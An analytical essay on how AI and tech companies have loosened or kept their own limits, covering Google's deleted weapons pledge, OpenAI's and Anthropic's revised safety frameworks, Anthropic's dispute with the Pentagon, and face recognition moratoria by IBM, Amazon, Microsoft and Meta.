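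Quick and complete withdrawals tend to involve features that a company can remove without losing much revenue, as with Meta's feature and McDonald's commercial. Google did something similar in February 2024, after its chatbot Gemini drew historical figures such as German soldiers of the 1940s as people of many races. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people but kept the rest of the product running. It restored the feature for subscribers about six months later.

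These cases don't show that companies usually withdraw cheap features when people object. Many companies may have ignored a few hundred complaints without anyone writing about it, and Coca-Cola kept an advertisement it could have pulled at little cost. The evidence on expensive products is stronger. None of these cases comes close to a large company scrapping one of its main AI products within days, without a serious defect or a legal threat, and journalists would hardly have missed one that did. When people objected to OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which the company wanted to keep, it changed the wording and kept the contract.

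## Cases where AI companies loosened their own limits

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models, which ruled out a contract like the one it later signed with the Pentagon. The company removed that phrase without announcing it, and The Intercept, an American news site, reported the change two days later. Companies usually publicise new limits but say little about dropping them, so the best evidence of loosening comes from comparing dated versions of the same document.

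### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, a week after telling staff that it would leave Project Maven. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list included weapons, surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, and anything likely to cause overall harm. Google added that it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

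Google may have lost one large contract because of the pledge. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security approvals the Pentagon wanted, so it might not have won anyway. In December 2022 Google won a share of JEDI's replacement, worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google could argue that this was consistent with its pledge because cloud computing isn't a weapon.

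On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of promises from its AI principles. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, confirmed the deletion from screenshots of the old page. When the news agency AFP asked about it, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises (Fortune, 2025). In that post Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI. They also described a "global competition" for "AI leadership", according to a second Fortune article (2025).

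In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, according to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). Outsiders could have found a breach by comparing a weapons contract with the 2018 list, but they cannot do this with the new text because Google decides what oversight is appropriate. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to Google about its vague language. The *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London tried to join a union that spring, partly because Google had deleted the list. Google did not restore it.

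The exclusions in Google's 2026 Pentagon contract are narrower than the 2018 list, which ruled out weapons whether or not a human controlled them.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from its models, in December 2023. The company promised not to release a model whose risk remained "high" or "critical" after safeguards, whatever other companies did. When it announced the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

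As conditions for the adjustment, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The Decoder noted the condition about overall risk and reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

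The condition on overall risk may be easy to meet. If a rival's model already helps people make weapons, a second such model adds less danger than the first did. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the rival's safeguards were comparable. But its promise to announce any adjustment is useful, because outsiders would otherwise learn of it only from a leak.

Fortune (2025) gathered reactions from people including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced technology. Critics also objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI said *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) was meant to focus more sharply on the most serious risks and strengthen the requirements for reducing them.

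A clause like this can affect a race before anyone invokes it. In the race models, a company takes care only if it thinks its rivals probably will too. A rival that reads the clause learns that OpenAI's care depends on how the least careful developer behaves. It also learns that cutting corners might not give it a lasting lead, since OpenAI could respond, which makes cutting corners a little less attractive.

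In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, as the foundation. Anthropic had already divided its promises between a legal document and a fuller voluntary one. A company with this arrangement may be able to loosen the voluntary document without breaching the legal one.

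### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divides models into safety levels, each with required safeguards. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models required safeguards it could not yet provide. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

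In a footnote to the 2023 text, Anthropic also addressed the argument it would later use. It wrote that another company's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to pose a catastrophic risk. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic would invoke it only in consultation with governments.

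| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its models outgrew its safeguards | An extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | When it could not meet the required safeguards, even with interim measures | Might lower the requirements if another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Only for "highly capable" models, and only if it clearly led the field or all relevant competitors had strong safeguards | No promise to delay in other cases |

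Anthropic therefore loosened the commitment twice. The 2024 change was in a footnote and easy to miss. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still promised to pause training if its security was inadequate. But it said it might lower its own protection if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection, reasoning that its models would then add little to the danger. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The same version also narrowed the security standard, which no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first put the standard into effect that month.

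The change on 24 February 2026 was larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved most of the demanding safeguards for future models into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Even for a highly capable model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that its model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will match them before going ahead.

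Neither situation is likely when several companies release comparable models within months of one another. A single careless competitor is enough to free Anthropic from its promise to match the others. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains the appendix on competitors. In April, the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

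Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals did. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, risk reports that cover some models it uses only internally.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so reaching one did not persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And no company could put some of the safeguards for later models in place alone. On this last point, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that one-sided commitments made little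 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The board approved the rewrite unanimously, according to Slashdot.

The old policy had also begun to affect the company's decisions. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic recorded in its online change log that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully do a junior researcher's job, but that this ability was becoming harder to rule out (Anthropic, 2026). Under the old policy, a model with that ability would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of models pursuing aims of their own. The new policy has a higher threshold and no longer requires that case. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had given in to it.

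Reactions were divided. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some now considered all such commitments worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, were critical at first but became more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest change to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they thought that under the old promise, releasing a dangerous model would have done more harm to Anthropic's reputation, because breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny. A risk report that admits to a high risk and justifies the release anyway will not attract the same scrutiny.

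### Face recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition within four days. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using the face-comparison feature of its Rekognition software for one year. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law governed it.

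The companies gave up little. Microsoft said it had not sold facial recognition to US police, and Amazon had few known police customers. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI and the Japanese company NEC continued to sell it. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that US immigration agents were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people from their faces.

The three limits have lasted to different degrees:

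- **IBM** signed a contract worth about $70 million with the British government in 2023 for a system that includes face matching for immigration officers and police, as The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported. IBM said that this was not general-purpose face recognition and did not involve mass surveillance.
- **Amazon** extended its moratorium in May 2021 "until further notice" and has announced no end to it. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI had started a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the moratorium, which covers only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations.
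- **Microsoft** went further. In 2024 it barred US police from using its hosted OpenAI models for face recognition, and barred police anywhere from using them for live recognition on mobile cameras. Congress has not passed the national law that Microsoft was waiting for.

In December 2025 Amazon extended face recognition to a different group of customers when its subsidiary Ring began offering doorbell cameras that recognise familiar faces. Visitors do not choose the camera and may not know that it can identify them. Ring left the feature out in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, which have laws on face recognition or biometric data.

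Meta also responded mainly to the law. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent, and Facebook users there sued over a feature that suggested names for faces in photos. A judge approved a $650 million settlement in February 2021. That November, Meta shut the feature down and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people, citing public concern and the lack of clear rules. In 2024 it settled with Texas for $1.4 billion over the same feature.

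Three months after the Texas settlement, Meta began testing face recognition again, to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts. Meta left out Illinois, Texas, Britain and the European Union at first. These uses are more defensible than tagging strangers, but the places Meta avoided suggest that legal risk had more influence than public opinion over where it brought the technology back.

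In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition, known internally as Name Tag, to its smart glasses. An internal document from May 2025 proposed launching the feature in a "dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups likely to attack it would have their resources "focused on other concerns". Meta said that similar products were already on the market and that it was still considering its options.

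The document is unusually direct evidence that a company considers its critics when it times a launch. Fear of backlash had some influence, since the company planned around it. But planners who expect critics to be too busy to respond will see less reason to change the product.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In the week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it refused to drop two other limits, its bans on mass surveillance and on weapons that strike without human oversight. Its models were already running on classified military networks, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In response, the government said on 27 February, hours before OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, that it would label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which restricts the use of its products in military work (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision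 to strike Pentagon deal*).

The contract was small compared with Anthropic's revenue, but the label threatened much more of that revenue, because many large companies that buy Anthropic's models also work for the military.

Courts have disagreed about the government's action against Anthropic. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to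 rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

Reputation helped Anthropic hold out. The company gained customers and had the support of many OpenAI employees. People covered the pavement outside OpenAI's offices with criticism in chalk, while the graffiti outside Anthropic's offices was mostly praise. But Anthropic refused before it could know customers would reward it, so the founders' convictions probably mattered more to that decision.

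Anthropic may also have had a practical reason to insist on the contract terms. Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, said Anthropic's military models had fewer built-in safeguards, which made the terms its main protection. OpenAI said it could also rely on technical controls. Mulligan was defending OpenAI's own deal, but if she was right, Anthropic would have had little control over those models without the terms.

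Altman made the strongest case against Anthropic's position. He was surprised that critics trusted unelected executives more than a government answerable to voters, and said he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government. This is a serious argument, because a company's ethical limits can be as arbitrary as its commercial ones. But a government that can punish a supplier for refusing its terms, when it could buy elsewhere, weakens a check on its own conduct. Voters also cannot easily judge what the military does on a classified network.

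### Which explanations fit

Companies most often blame competition when they loosen a limit. That explanation fits OpenAI's clause, which explicitly refers to rivals, and partly fits Google. Late in 2024, Meta opened its models to US defence agencies, Anthropic joined Palantir to supply them, and OpenAI formed a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. Google deleted its pledge within three months. But Alphabet was highly profitable, so competition did not threaten its survival. It had also faced competition for military work in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft were pursuing the JEDI contract, and chose restraint, so something other than competition must have changed.

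Two changes stand out. Google's staff had lost influence, as the company showed when it dismissed about 50 protesters in 2024, and US politics had shifted. Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, on the day Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety. Google deleted its pledge about two weeks later. The new government made federal safety rules less likely and military work more attractive, both of which favoured loosening.

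Politics also fits Anthropic's explanation, but less well. By February 2026, prospects for federal rules were poor, while California's SB 53 had just taken effect. If Anthropic had made its promise only to prevent regulation, it would have had no reason to keep a stricter voluntary policy once the law was in force. But Anthropic had supported SB 53, so this reading is doubtful.

The best reason to relax a limit would be new evidence that the risk had fallen, but none of these companies showed that it had. Google cited no such evidence. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Its evidence was that safeguards would be hard to build and that its tests could prove little, which may justify changing a policy without showing that the models are safer.

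Changes of leadership explain little of this loosening. Throughout the period, Pichai led Google, Amodei led Anthropic, and Altman led OpenAI except for a few days in 2023. OpenAI did lose several senior safety staff in 2024, including Jan Leike, who said that safety had come second to products. The clearest effect of a new leader was to tighten limits at IBM, which gave up general-purpose face recognition only two months after Arvind Krishna became chief executive.

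Fading press attention is consistent with Meta's plan for its glasses and may have helped IBM, whose British contract came three years after the protests. It doesn't fit Anthropic's case, because the company published its reasons at length and discussed them in an interview with *TIME*. It also doesn't explain why Microsoft tightened its rules in 2024, long after the protests.

In most of these cases, how much a company would lose by keeping its promise when it applies seems to matter. Google's pledge became more expensive to keep as the military market grew. Anthropic made its commitment to pause when no model was close to requiring a pause, and revised it when the company could see models approaching the levels where keeping it would be expensive.

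### Whether one company's restraint makes the world safer

Anthropic makes a serious argument for its rewrite. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do, so a company that pauses removes only its own contribution. The others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer study the most advanced models or influence policy. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

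Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each add one percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls from 3 points to 2. If its customers and researchers move to the other two and raise the risk from each by 0.6 points, the total rises to 3.2. The pause still helps if the increase is less than half a point each. So the argument depends on how much a pause speeds up rivals or makes them more careless, and nobody has measured this.

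The calculation also leaves out what others might learn from a pause. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious, and could have prompted governments to act. Anthropic thinks its evidence is too ambiguous to persuade governments. Both could be right at different times, since a pause might look like a false alarm after an uncertain test result but be convincing after a serious accident.

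Every developer can also argue that its own restraint would achieve nothing, with OpenAI pointing to xAI and Anthropic to OpenAI. This conclusion is also profitable, which doesn't make it wrong but gives outsiders reason to ask for evidence that the company would act differently if the facts changed. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning means it should press harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies, 11 of which had adopted similar frameworks, will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

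The Pentagon dispute is some evidence that one company's restraint can change others' conduct. The military got its AI from OpenAI on the same day, which supports the view that a company that refuses alone achieves nothing. But Anthropic's refusal meant OpenAI had to defend its contract in public, and within days OpenAI obtained stronger wording on surveillance than it had first signed.

Anthropic's argument is weaker for harms that a company causes through a particular product. If Meta leaves face recognition out of its glasses, strangers gain some protection even if a smaller company sells glasses that have it, because fewer people will wear them.

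### What the lasting limits have in common

| Limit | Cost of keeping it | How outsiders could detect a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ban on AI for weapons | Growing, as military demand rose | From contracts, if these became public | Deleted after more than six years |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Possibly its place among the leading developers | Mainly from the company's own tests | Loosened in 2024, replaced in 2026 |
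| Anthropic's limits on military use | A contract and a government penalty | From the public dispute over the terms | Still in force |
| IBM's exit from general-purpose face recognition | Low | From public contracts | Disputed since 2023 |
| Amazon's police moratorium | Low | From public records | Extended, but narrow |
| Microsoft's ban on sales to US police | Close to zero | From public records | Kept and widened |

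Limits tended to last when they cost companies little revenue. Microsoft's ban has survived for more than six years partly because the company had no such sales to lose, so it is weak evidence that a company would give up revenue. Anthropic's limits on military use are the only ones in the table that a company kept when they became expensive.

A limit is also more likely to hold if it is simple. "We do not sell this to US police" requires no judgement about the state of the technology, so staff, journalists and customers can tell if the company abandons it. Anthropic's promise to pause depended on tests whose results even the company found hard to interpret, and keeping it would have meant declaring its own model dangerous. Google's pledge on weapons was fairly clear, but the company still dropped it.

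Laws that let people or states sue had the most consistent effect. Ring and Meta both kept face recognition out of Illinois and Texas while offering it elsewhere, and their restraint in those states does not depend on continued public pressure.

Anthropic's military limits have had less time to fail than Google's pledge did. They have survived about nine months of open conflict with the government, while the company had sympathetic customers and wide press coverage. Google's pledge also looked secure in its first year, when its staff were still paying attention to it.
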